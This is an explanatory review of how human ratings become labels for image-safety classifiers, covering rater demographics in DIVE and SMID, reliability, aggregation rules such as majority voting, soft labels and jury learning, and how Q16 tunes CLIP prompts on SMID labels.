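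The gaps between regions thus remain when one compares people of similar age, gender or status. It is less clear whether the gaps between women and men, or between young and old, hold in other countries. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) tested this in eight datasets, including DIVE, and found good evidence that the effects of age and gender vary between cultures only in the data from Davani and colleagues. That dataset was the largest of the eight and the only one with a balanced mix of ages and genders in each culture, so the others may have been too small or too unbalanced to show such variation. The dataset's own paper, *D3CODE* (2024), can't serve as independent confirmation because it covers the same 4,309 participants. The gap between Black and White raters is even harder to generalize to other countries,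 since these categories mean something different in Ghana or Brazil, if they are used there at all.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many unsafe items a culturally narrow pool of raters would miss. They divided countries into four blocs, according to whether people's values are more traditional or secular and whether they stress survival or self-expression. They counted the items that a majority in exactly one bloc would probably consider unsafe. In DIVE, they found 123 such items among the 887 pictures with enough ratings, or 13.9%. The share was about 11 to 13% in most of the text datasets.

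These counts are generous. For DIVE, any score above 0 out of 4 counted as "unsafe", and a bloc needed only three ratings. If two out of three people give a picture a 1, the formula puts the probability that most of their bloc finds it unsafe at 69%, which can be enough. With a stricter cut-off, the overall share falls to about 3%. DIVE's raters also differed mostly in where they were born, not where they lived. Once the researchers knew the raters' age, gender and ethnicity, cultural background did not improve predictions of their scores, though it did in six of the other seven datasets.

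Some images are harmless in one place and harmful in another, and *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tests image generators on such scenes. It is still unclear how common they are in an ordinary collection.

### Can demographics predict a person's rating?

Evidence suggests that a designer cannot learn what individuals think from their age, gender and ethnicity. This counts against Rastogi and colleagues' description of demographics as "a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints" if they mean that demographics predict individual views.

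Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict individual ratings in five text datasets, with 2,614 American raters in all. The tasks included judging offensiveness, politeness and safety. One version of the model received only the text. A second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an arbitrary number that identified the rater.

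The demographic details helped a little for raters whose other answers the model had seen in training, and the identifying number helped much more. For new raters, the details made almost no difference. The researchers suspected that the model had been using the details to identify individual raters. A dataset may contain only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, so that description is enough to identify her. The model had indeed learned how particular people answer, since the improvement came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits and there was no consistent gain for raters with common combinations.

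This evidence has limits. It concerns text, the main model was fairly small, and Orlikowski and colleagues point to earlier work by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted ratings better than identities did. But a reanalysis of DIVE itself leads to a similar conclusion. Saakyan and colleagues split each score into parts:

score = overall average + effect of the picture + effect of the rater + noise

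A rater's effect is how much stricter or more lenient than average that person is. Adding gender, age and ethnicity to the model reduced the variance of this effect by 8.9% in DIVE, and by about 5% on average across the eight datasets. The improvement in DIVE was clearly significant, which confirms that its groups differ, but more than 90% of the variation in strictness remained unexplained. The analysis is not a replication with new raters, and two of the three researchers had also worked on DIVE.

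The predictions may be weak partly because a trait's effect depends on the rater's other traits and on the content. In *Who and What*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of offensive or hateful language. In two of them, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself after the researchers allowed for differences between individuals, but some combinations did. Among conservatives, older raters gave lower hate speech scores than younger ones, while among liberals older raters gave higher scores. Such effects can cancel out when averaged over everybody. DIVE did not record political views, so its tiny age gap could hide a similar pattern.

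Maurer and colleagues also split the raters in Davani and colleagues' data into two halves with a similar mix of characteristics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A designer who replaces one rater pool with another of the same composition may not find the same group differences.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average. It also notes that demographics matter less for tasks with little social content. Even the same person's ratings can vary. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated the same images twice, six months apart, and the two rounds agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.54), although most of the changes were small. This is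 only one person, but it suggests that no description of a rater, however detailed, could predict every rating.

### Why small gaps can still matter

The choice of raters still matters, because a classifier learns from labels that combine several ratings. Averaging over many people partly cancels out individual quirks, but it does not remove a difference that the whole group shares.

Suppose 48% of people in a lenient group and 53% in a strict group would flag a certain picture, and the majority of raters decides its label. Knowing someone's group would barely help you guess their vote. Five raters from the lenient group would label the picture inappropriate 46% of the time, and five from the strict group 56% of the time, so chance matters more than the choice of group. With 1,001 raters, the figures are about 10% and 97%. Hiring more people from the same group makes the label more stable,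 but also makes it depend more on the choice of group.

In the variances that Davani and colleagues report, personal differences account for 39.5 and country and region for 3.6. Averaging the ratings of n people from one country reduces the personal part to 39.5 ÷ n but leaves the 3.6 unchanged. Ignoring other noise, the two are equal at about 11 raters. With more raters than that, the choice of country affects the average more than the choice of individuals.

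How many labels change depends on how many images are close to the threshold. Almost any pool of raters would do for a collection of clearly harmless and clearly horrifying pictures. For pictures like those in DIVE, a designer would do better to recruit from several groups and record who gave which rating. The designer can then check whether a group's scores would have changed the labels, instead of assuming that they will.

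### Asking a model to imitate a group

Recruiting raters from 30 groups is expensive, so Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a language model could answer in the raters' place. They used a small version of Gemma, Google's open model, which can also read images. They gave it the pictures and requests and told it to take the perspective of, for example, an Asian woman aged 44 or over. They compared its scores with those of real raters using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if two sets of scores put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

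Without mention of a group, the correlation was 0.02. Mentioning the group raised it to 0.23, and adding examples of human ratings did not improve it further. If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.23 means the model put two pictures in the same order as the human raters about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The improvement may have little to do with the group. The instructions that described a group also defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe. The instructions without a group called for a harmfulness score between 0 and 4 without defining either end. If the model doesn't apply the scale in a consistent direction, its scores will hardly correlate with anyone's. The correlations for the individual groups were all between about 0.21 and 0.25, which doesn't suggest much imitation either. A better test would be whether the model's scores match those of young Black women more closely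 when it is told to answer as one of them than when it is told to answer as an older White man.

People agree with each other only weakly too, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the model is worse than a single rater. But a dataset's makers can average over many raters. By a standard formula, the average of k ratings with reliability r has a reliability of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

For 25 ratings with DIVE's reliability of 0.24, this comes to about 0.89. Asking the model 25 times would not help in the same way, because the researchers had set it to give its most likely answer, so it would repeat the same mistakes. Labels based on its scores would look perfectly consistent but still poorly reflect what the group thinks.

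Other models have not solved the problem so far. Saakyan and colleagues tested how well four models, two of them trained for the task, could predict whether most people in each of the four cultural blocs would find a text unsafe. On two datasets, the models did better than answering "unsafe" every time. On the third, from Davani and colleagues, which was the only one to cover all four blocs, they did not reliably do better. All four models were fairly small, and the strongest current ones might do better, but a designer would need real ratings from each group to find out.

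Saakyan and colleagues see more promise in using models to find the items that cultures will disagree about, so that people can rate those first. Their best model scored 0.72 on a measure that combines how many of these items it finds with how often its picks are right. Marking every item as disputed would have scored about 0.67, so for now the model would save raters little work.

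## Turning many ratings into one label

After choosing the question and the raters, dataset makers still have to choose a rule for combining the ratings. Different rules can produce different labels from the same answers.

Crone, Bode and colleagues built SMID, the database behind Q16, mainly for psychological experiments on moral judgement, although they expected computer vision researchers to use it too (*The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, 2018). SMID's average ratings are very stable, but they hide a lot of disagreement among raters, and for some pictures a slightly different group of raters would change the label.

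### The photographs and their raters

Crone and colleagues had other people find most of the photographs, so that the researchers' own choices would not bias the collection. They recruited 476 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. About 90% were in the United States and 10% in India. Each person received two of 50 moral concepts, such as "Theft", "Wholesomeness" or "Cruelty in the animal kingdom", and looked for ten pictures of each on Flickr or Wikimedia Commons.

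This produced 4,092 usable pictures, and the researchers added 362 more once participants mostly returned pictures that others had already found. Removing pictures without a permissive licence left 3,726. Another 285 workers then checked for famous people, prominent text, logos and drawings, and the researchers excluded a picture if most of the workers who checked it found any of these. A classifier can't learn from the remaining 2,941 photographs how people judge cartoons or memes.

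The raters were 1,812 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and 904 psychology undergraduates at the University of Melbourne, so the people in India influenced what SMID's pictures show but not their moral ratings. Each rater received a batch of 30 to 40 pictures and completed the sentence "This image portrays something …" on a scale from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). They also rated the pictures on seven other scales, including how pleasant each picture was and how much it made them think of fairness or purity. The average picture received about 35 ratings on each scale.

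To keep a lack of political diversity from skewing the ratings, the researchers had every picture rated on every scale by at least five liberals, five conservatives and five moderates or others among the American workers, and by at least five Australian students. This fixed the politics of only 15 of the 35 or so raters, but it prevented any label from depending on one political group alone. Other traits were less balanced. Only about 41% of the raters were men, and a third were students with an average age of 19. Crone and colleagues acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers can differ from the general population in ways the study did not balance, and expect gender, religiosity and vegetarianism to affect how people judge particular images.

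They also see limits in the photographs. A punch is easy to photograph, but a picture of marital infidelity has to show who is married to whom. Many of SMID's immoral pictures therefore show harm or impurity, and fewer show unfairness, betrayal or disrespect for authority. SMID also over-represents what photographers choose to take and share, and perhaps an American view of the world, because photographers in the United States use permissive licences more than those elsewhere. A classifier that learns immorality from these pictures will probably recognise violence and filth better than cheating.

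### Reliable averages from raters who disagree

Crone and colleagues calculated the reliability of a single rating and of the average over all of a picture's raters. The reliability of a single rating is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the pictures, rather than from differences between raters or from chance. For morality, this share was only "fair", which by a common rule of thumb means between 0.40 and 0.60. The reliability of the average was "excellent", or at least 0.75.

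Both results can be true, as the formula applied above to DIVE's ratings shows. For a single-rating reliability of 0.5 and 35 raters, this formula, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, gives

(35 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 34 × 0.5) = 17.5 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.97

Half of the variation in the ratings doesn't come from the pictures, and averaging has removed almost all of that half. If 35 new people from the same pool rated the same pictures, their averages would correlate at about 0.97 with the original averages. But any two individuals' ratings would still correlate at only about 0.5, however many people rated the pictures.

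"Excellent" reliability is also easy to reach. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, averaging three ratings is enough to reach 0.75. In a dataset of drawings that *PainterBench* (2026) cites, one person's rating of a drawing's creativity had a reliability of 0.39, and the average of eight ratings had 0.84. A highly reliable average is therefore repeatable, but most people might not agree with it.

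Average ratings may not reflect how individual raters respond. Pictures that made people think of care or harm also tended to make them think of fairness or cheating, with a correlation of 0.58 between the average ratings. When Crone and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each person, it averaged 0.32 and was negative for 11% of people.

Little of the disagreement seems to come from some raters being stricter overall than others. Across all eight scales, a version of the reliability measure that ignores such differences was only about 0.04 higher. Most of the disagreement was about particular pictures or was due to chance.

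### Three reasons for a wide spread

For some SMID pictures, nearly all raters gave the same answer about morality. For others, the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically lie from their average, was around 1.5 points on a scale that is only four points long. Crone and colleagues suggest three sources of such spread besides random noise:

- Ambiguity: people see different things in the picture. Two boys on the ground may be fighting or playing.
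- Ambivalence: one person has both positive and negative feelings about what the picture shows.
- Divisiveness: people agree about what the picture shows but judge it differently because their moral concerns differ.

Suppose three photographs each receive fifteen 2s and fifteen 4s. The first shows the two boys. The second shows a man stealing bread for a hungry child, and many raters could have given either answer. The third shows a smiling hunter with a dead deer, which hunters and vegetarians interpret the same way but judge differently. All three have an average of 3.0 and the same standard deviation, so you can't tell from either number why the raters disagreed.

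Each problem has a different remedy. A caption might clarify what the boys are doing. The researchers could ask raters separately how good and how bad the theft is. More information won't settle the argument about the hunter, so somebody has to decide whose judgement the label should follow.

When raters have supplied some personal details, statistics can help identify divisive items. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use a measure of polarisation that is 0 when the ratings have a single peak and close to 1 when they have two peaks of similar height. If the ratings have two peaks overall but women's and men's ratings each have only one, gender probably explains part of the split. They compare each grouping with random groupings of the same sizes to guard against coincidence. In four text datasets on toxicity and hate speech, gender and race consistently explained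 some of the polarisation, and groups that were further apart, such as very religious and irreligious people, disagreed more.

They estimate that such an analysis needs no more than about 20 raters per item, so SMID has enough raters for it in principle. With the more common five raters, they found comments whose polarisation no grouping of the raters could explain. They found no such comments in datasets with 70 or more raters per item, but that is weak evidence that groups explain all the polarisation there. Their test looked for any group of at least three people without a split, and among 70 people, three will almost always agree.

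SMID's users can at least look up how much raters disagreed, because the published data include standard deviations. *Predictive cues elicit a liminal confirmation bias in the moral evaluation*, an experiment at Kyushu University, selected SMID pictures by the spread of their ratings as well as by the average. Anyone who selects by the average alone puts the pictures of the boys, the thief and the hunter in the same group.

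### One rater across the cut-off

In their graphs, Crone and colleagues coloured pictures as morally bad if their average rating was below 2.5 and as morally good if it was above 3.5. The paper gives no moral or statistical argument for these thresholds, though they are natural places to divide a five-point scale. *The Role of Temperature in Moral Decision-Making* later used 30 "moral" pictures rated above 3.5 and 30 "immoral" ones rated below 2.5, and the makers of Q16 adopted the same thresholds. SMID is now also available on Hugging Face as a machine learning dataset, *Socio-Moral Image Database*, with the pictures already split for training and testing.

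Suppose 30 people rate a photograph. A lenient group gives it an average of 3.0 and a strict group gives it 1.4. The overall average depends on how many people from each group happened to be among the 30:

| Lenient raters | Strict raters | Overall average | Below 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | (60 + 14) ÷ 30 = 2.47 | Yes: "immoral" |
| 21 | 9 | (63 + 12.6) ÷ 30 = 2.52 | No |
| 22 | 8 | (66 + 11.2) ÷ 30 = 2.57 | No |

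Replacing one strict person with a lenient one is enough to change the label, while the photograph and both groups' standards stay the same.

SMID's high reliability doesn't prevent this, because it mostly reflects how well the averages separate very different pictures, such as a beating and a rescue. If ratings of a picture have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 35 ratings has a standard error of 1 ÷ √35, or 0.17, so a picture with an average between about 2.2 and 2.8 could have a true value on the other side of 2.5. Crone and colleagues estimate that making the averages twice as precise would take 10,000 to 13,000 raters.

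Averaging also gives extra weight to people who give extreme ratings. In the first row of the table, if every lenient rater answered 3, two thirds of the raters did not consider the photograph immoral, but it still gets the label because the others rated it strongly immoral. This could be an advantage if the strict raters noticed something the rest missed, such as a racist symbol, but it is a disadvantage if they simply use the ends of the scale more freely.

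### What a majority vote discards

With yes-or-no answers, the usual rule is a majority vote. It gives every answer equal weight but discards the minority's. Suppose 30% of a large pool would call a picture harmful, and five randomly chosen members vote. The probability that at least three of them say "harmful" is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

The picture will therefore get the label "acceptable" 84% of the time, with no trace of the people who object. Other rules would treat the same picture very differently:

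| "Harmful" votes required out of five | If 10% of the pool objects | If 30% objects | If 70% objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 8% | 47% | 97% |
| 3 (majority) | 1% | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 17% |

A designer who worries most about missing harmful pictures could require only one or two votes to flag a picture, but would then flag many that hardly anyone minds. A majority rule is not inherently neutral between these two errors.

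Chance also makes the labels inconsistent, even when each rater is consistent. If a dataset contains 100 similar pictures to which 30% of people object, about 16 will get the label "harmful" and the rest won't, depending on who voted on each. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe the same problem for text, where two sentences with the same offensive phrase can get opposite labels because different people judged them.

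*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, goes further and calls majority voting a main source of demographic discrimination. It argues that the result typically reflects a Western, White, male perspective. Majority voting can plausibly discriminate where a minority recognises an insult that others don't, but whose perspective the result reflects depends on the rater pool. Men were a minority of SMID's raters, and White men weren't a majority of DIVE's balanced pool either. Gender and ethnicity also predict individual ratings poorly, so outvoted raters will often belong to the same groups as the majority.

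### Keeping the whole distribution

Instead of choosing one answer, a dataset's makers can keep the share of raters who gave each answer. A picture that 30% of raters call harmful then has the label 0.30. Researchers call this a soft label. During training, a common loss for a picture with label q and score p is

loss = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

Majority voting makes a pool of raters look more united than it is. When each label is one person's rating, the average training loss is smallest if the program's score equals the share of people who object. The program therefore learns a score of about 0.30 for pictures to which 30% of people object. If the labels came from majority votes of five, it would learn a score of about 0.16 for the same pictures, because only 16% of them would be labeled "harmful". For pictures to which 70% of people object, it would learn 0.84.

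Soft labels also postpone the choice of threshold. A website for children could hide everything above 0.2, and a war archive could put warnings only on pictures above 0.8. Both could use the same classifier, and anyone could see which threshold each had picked.

SMID's users can already do this in a simple form, because Crone and colleagues published the proportion of ratings below, at and above the midpoint for every picture. With new data, the main difficulty is collecting enough ratings for each picture. Five ratings can only give shares of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and if the true share is 30%, the standard error is about 20 percentage points. With 35 ratings it is about 8 points, and with 100 it is about 5. Training on many similar pictures can partly make up for this, but testing whether the classifier gets the shares right is harder.

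Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, estimated how many ratings such tests need. They simulated a perfect model, whose answers came from the same raters as the reference answers, and a worse one with 30% of its answers altered at random. They then checked how much data it took to tell the two apart. For a set of conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, measures that compare whole distributions could distinguish the models with as few as 1,000 ratings in total, but they worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per conversation, far more than the usual three to five. For a set of social media comments, far fewer ratings per comment were often enough.

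Pandita and colleagues also found that researchers become overconfident if they ignore that one person rates many items. This applies to SMID, where roughly the same 23 to 34 people rated all the pictures in a batch. If several of them were unusually sensitive to blood, every bloody picture in that batch would get a lower average rating.

### Modelling each rater

A soft label records how many people object but not whether the same people object to similar pictures. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran therefore trained a model to predict each rater's answers separately. All raters share the large part of the network that processes the text, but each has their own small final layer, called a head. In training, only the heads of people who rated an item contribute to the loss for that item. When a new item arrives, every head predicts its rater's answer. The operator can then take a majority vote,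 look at the spread of predictions, or apply some other rule.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which eighteen people had labelled for hate speech, with about three ratings per post. Taking the raters' majority vote as correct, they scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. The model with separate heads scored 59.5 out of 100 and took 22 minutes to train, while an ordinary model trained on majority votes scored 57.3 and took 20 minutes. Separate models for each rater took 158 minutes to train and scored only 53.5, because each was trained on just one person's labels.

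Despite its higher score, the model with heads found only 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69% for the ordinary model, though it wrongly labelled fewer posts as hateful. On six tasks about recognising emotions, with 82 raters, it did better on two and worse on four, but most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Its clearer benefit was that the spread of its predictions matched the raters' disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. An operator could use this spread to identify disputed items and send them to a person.

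This method needs many answers from each rater, and it needs them recorded individually, which many datasets don't publish. In the emotion data, some people had never marked a given emotion as present in the training set, so their heads had no positive examples to learn from. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 ratings, the model beat the ordinary one on four of the six tasks. SMID's raters judged the morality of only 30 to 40 pictures each, which is far too few to train a separate head for each of the 2,716 raters. Keeping individual records also creates a privacy risk, because a model of how someone judges hate speech can reveal their political and moral views.

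One possible solution is to give similar raters a common head. Davani and colleagues proposed this for large pools of raters, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) develops the idea by clustering raters by how much they agree. Another is to show a language model a person's past answers and ask it to predict the next one. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition where this worked well. Fifteen teams predicted ratings of sarcasm, irony and two other properties of texts, and the three best systems all predicted individual raters first, then derived the overall distribution from those predictions. The winning team found that past answers helped a lot, while demographic details hardly helped, although a team with a smaller model benefited from knowing nationality and ethnicity.

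The second-placed team used only ten past answers per person, so SMID's 30 to 40 might be enough for this approach. But nobody in the competition tried it with images, and the test included only people whose past answers the systems already had. The gains were also uneven. For irony, where 506 people had rated posts in nine languages, the winner predicted 28.9% of individual answers wrongly, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent answer.

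### Choosing a jury

Knowing how each rater would answer still leaves the operator to decide whose answers should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, want developers to make this choice openly. A developer fills, say, twelve seats on an imaginary jury by specifying who should sit in them, such as six women and six men, or four Black jurors for comments about race. For each new comment, the system then goes through these steps:

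1. It predicts the score that every rater in the dataset would give the comment.
2. It randomly picks raters who fit the twelve seats and averages their predicted scores.
3. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages and compares it with a threshold.

The developer can also see how many of the juries would have decided otherwise, and what smallest change in composition would reverse the verdict.

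The data were 107,620 social media comments, each with five ratings on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4. Most of the 17,280 raters had judged only about 20 comments. Separate heads would work poorly with so few ratings per person, so the researchers adapted a method for recommending films, which predicts each person's ratings partly from those of people with similar tastes. Its predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that predicts the same score for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using information about individuals.

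Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each compose a jury, and analysed 16 of the results. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool. The juries changed about 14% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, and the changes were concentrated among comments that had divided the original raters. Some of the changes may not be due to who sat on the juries, because the jury system and the ordinary classifier were also different models. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that mirrored the original pool, using the same model for both, would have isolated the effect of composition.

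Gordon and colleagues argue that a developer should know who disagrees and why, as well as what percentage. If a comment appears on a forum for transgender people, it could matter a great deal whether the 30% who find it hateful are mostly transgender. Their system can show who disagrees, but it has to guess what those people think, and its simulated jurors can't explain their reasons or persuade each other as real jurors might.

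The method requires personal details about raters, some as sensitive as sexual orientation, and enough raters from every group a developer might want on a jury. A developer can also pick a bigoted jury, by accident or on purpose. And a company might blame an unpopular decision on "the jury", although the company chose the jurors and the threshold. Gordon and colleagues therefore want companies to publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones.

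Even with a carefully chosen jury, the average depends on how many lenient and strict jurors it has. If eight lenient and four strict jurors rated the photograph from the table above, its average would again be 2.47. With nine and three it would be 2.60, so the developer's choice for one seat would decide the verdict. A jury drawn from SMID's raters could give conservatives or students more seats, but it could not include anyone living in Egypt or Japan.

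## Steering a pre-trained model with the labels

SMID's labels cover fewer than 3,000 photographs, too few to teach a program from scratch what a gun, a wound or a funeral looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore built Q16 on CLIP, which could already recognise such things, and used the labels only to steer it. Q16's standard comes partly from SMID's raters and partly from the people whose pictures and captions CLIP had learned from. The labels set the boundary between inappropriate pictures and acceptable ones, based on which pictures CLIP represents as similar. Nobody seems to have measured how much CLIP and the labels each contribute to Q16's classifications.

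A pre-trained model is especially useful for rare content. In *Inferring Offensiveness In Images From Natural Language Supervision*, an earlier version of the same work, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) recall that Facebook's systems missed the live video of the Christchurch mosque shootings. Facebook explained that such systems learn from large volumes of similar content, and that attacks like this are rare.

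### Pictures and sentences in one space

CLIP has two networks called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. You can picture such a list, called an embedding, as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

OpenAI trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains. Each training step compares every image in a batch of pairs with every text. Four pairs give 16 combinations, of which four are correct. Training adjusts the encoders so that their outputs for an image and a text become more similar if the two belong together and less similar if they don't. A photograph of a dog on a beach ends up closer to the sentence "a dog on a beach" than to "a plate of pasta".

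The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(x, z) = E_image(x) · E_text(z) ÷ (‖E_image(x)‖ × ‖E_text(z)‖)

Here x is an image, z is a sentence, and E_image(x) and E_text(z) are their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The double bars mean the length of an arrow, and dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions to compare. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

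CLIP can therefore sort images without labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. You write one sentence, called a prompt, for each class and assign the image to the class whose prompt it is most similar to.

If many people wrote "horrific" in captions for pictures of car crashes, training will have moved such pictures closer to that word.

### Tuning two prompts

Schramowski and colleagues turned CLIP into Q16 as follows:

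1. They labelled a SMID picture "inappropriate" if its average morality rating was below 2.5, and used pictures rated above 3.5 as counterexamples.
2. They wrote two prompts, "This image is about something negative" and the same sentence with "positive". They also tried "immoral" and "moral", "blameworthy" and "praiseworthy", and "bad behavior" and "good behavior", but these worked less well.
3. They ran both prompts through CLIP's text encoder once to get two embeddings.
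4. They computed how similar each training image was to the two embeddings and turned the similarities into scores.
5. They adjusted the two embeddings slightly to bring the scores closer to the labels, and repeated this many times. Both encoders stayed frozen, meaning that none of CLIP's own parameters changed.

The score for "inappropriate" is

score = exp(s_neg) ÷ (exp(s_neg) + exp(s_pos))

where s_neg and s_pos are the image's similarities to the negative and the positive prompt. Equal similarities give a score of 0.5, and a higher similarity to the negative prompt raises it. The loss is

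L = −(1 ÷ |X|) × Σ y · log(ŷ)

X is a batch of images, |X| is the number of images in it, and Σ adds up the results for all of them. The symbol ŷ stands for an image's two scores, one for each prompt. The label y has the same form, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the other, so only the score for the correct class counts. The algorithm that adjusts the embeddings to reduce L is called gradient descent. (The paper's formula asks for the embeddings that maximise L, which must be a slip, since L is a loss.)

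An image might have a similarity of 0.27 to the negative prompt and 0.23 to the positive one. Programs that use CLIP usually multiply the similarities by a constant, often 100, which pushes the scores closer to 0 or 1 without changing which prompt scores higher. With a constant of 100, the image's score is about 0.98. The image then adds only 0.02 to the sum if its label is "inappropriate", but 4.0 if its label is "acceptable". In the second case, the next adjustment will move the negative prompt away from images like this one.

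In the best-performing version of CLIP, an embedding has 512 entries, so the raters' labels determine 1,024 numbers, while CLIP's roughly 150 million parameters stay fixed. Tuning can only choose a flat boundary through a space that CLIP has already arranged. If the image encoder puts a man covered in red paint in almost the same place as a man covered in blood, no group of raters can make Q16 treat the two differently.

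Tuning also makes the standard harder to interpret. The adjusted embeddings no longer correspond to any sentence, so nobody can look up what Q16's negative prompt now means. To illustrate the prompts, Schramowski and colleagues looked for the SMID pictures closest to each and found a clearly positive scene for one and possibly inappropriate content for the other.

### 96.3% on the clear cases

The researchers tested Q16 by ten-fold cross-validation. They trained it on nine tenths of the labelled images (about 1,506), tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different test images. For comparison, they adapted ResNet-50, an older type of network, after pre-training on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures labelled by the object or animal they show. These were the results in 2022:

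| Network | Pre-training | What the SMID labels changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | A new final layer only | 78.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | All layers | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | A new final layer only | 82.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | All layers | 85.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | Two prompts | 90.6% |
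| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | Two prompts | 94.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | Two prompts | 96.3% |

Labeling every image inappropriate would have been right 57% of the time. The best version of Q16 misclassified about 62 of 1,674 images.

But SMID contains 2,941 images, and the researchers excluded 1,267 of them (43%) from both training and testing because their average ratings were between 2.5 and 3.5. The accuracy of 96.3% therefore covers only images with average ratings clearly above or below 3. If Q16 did no better than a coin toss at predicting which side of 3 the excluded images fall on, its accuracy on the whole collection would be about 76%. If it got three quarters of them right, its accuracy would be 87%.

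Leaving out pictures with middling ratings makes sense for training, because a label for a picture rated 2.9 would be mostly noise. It is less suitable for testing a program that will have to classify ordinary pictures. The counterexamples were photographs that raters found praiseworthy, such as people helping each other, so Q16 learned to tell bad from good rather than bad from ordinary. It has no "neither" option, so even a picture of a parked car is classified by whichever of the two prompts it is closer to.

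### How much CLIP had already learned

Before any tuning, the handwritten prompts did about as well as the ResNet-50 classifiers, which had a new final layer and had learned from all the training images. Tuning on 60 labelled images, 4% of the training set, raised accuracy above 90%. Schramowski and Kersting conclude that pre-training gives models like CLIP the knowledge needed to recognise offensive images. They add that CLIP's image embeddings roughly separate SMID's moral and immoral pictures even without prompts.

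The result for the untrained prompts is good evidence for this, because those prompts work only if CLIP has learned from captions that words like "negative" go with pictures of this kind. The accuracy after tuning is weaker evidence. If all the labels were reversed, the two prompts would swap places and the accuracy would be just as high. Tuning shows that CLIP can tell the two groups of pictures apart, which a model could do without associating either group with anything bad.

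Even networks that never see a caption learn features that can predict people's reactions. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested 180 networks on photographs that people had rated for pleasantness, emotional intensity or beauty. They left the networks unchanged and fitted a linear formula to predict the ratings from the networks' features. Networks trained only to recognise objects explained on average 54% of the variation in average ratings that was not due to noise, and the best purely visual network explained 73%. Fitting the formula still required human ratings. A network that can tell a wasp from a kitten has the information needed to predict which one people like, even if nothing in it represents liking.

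Guessing gives 57%, untrained prompts about 80% and tuned prompts 96%, but the gains of about 23 and 16 points don't measure the separate contributions of CLIP and the raters. The researchers chose the words "positive" and "negative" because they matched SMID's labels best, so even the untrained result depends a little on the raters. Sixty labelled images also represent about 2,100 ratings, which is more human judgement than "60 examples" suggests.

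The raters and the captions probably agree about most of these pictures. Almost everyone prefers a rescue to a beating, so a classifier that gets such pictures right could have learned to do so from either source. Only pictures on which the raters and captions disagree can show whose judgement the classifier follows, and many of those are probably among the 1,267 that the researchers left out.

The two sources may also share a culture. SMID's raters lived in the United States and Australia. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how image generators depict different cultures, cites earlier research that found an American and European bias in a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. If CLIP's output matches the ratings, that may only be because similar people wrote the captions and gave the ratings.

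### Why freezing CLIP matters

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted a bias in a pre-trained model to see whether it would survive new training. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a network on the altered dataset, and then adapted it to other tasks using pictures without the square. Adding the square to a test picture still made the adapted network more likely to misclassify it. They then put squares on random pictures in the new training data, so that the square no longer predicted anything. Retraining all the layers on this data removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely.

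In a similar case with faces, a network was pre-trained on pictures in which men were mostly old and women mostly young. It still tended to classify men as old after its last layer was adapted with equal numbers of old and young men and women. Q16 leaves even more of its pre-trained model unchanged. If web captions associate some group of people with crime, balanced labels from SMID might not fully correct that association.

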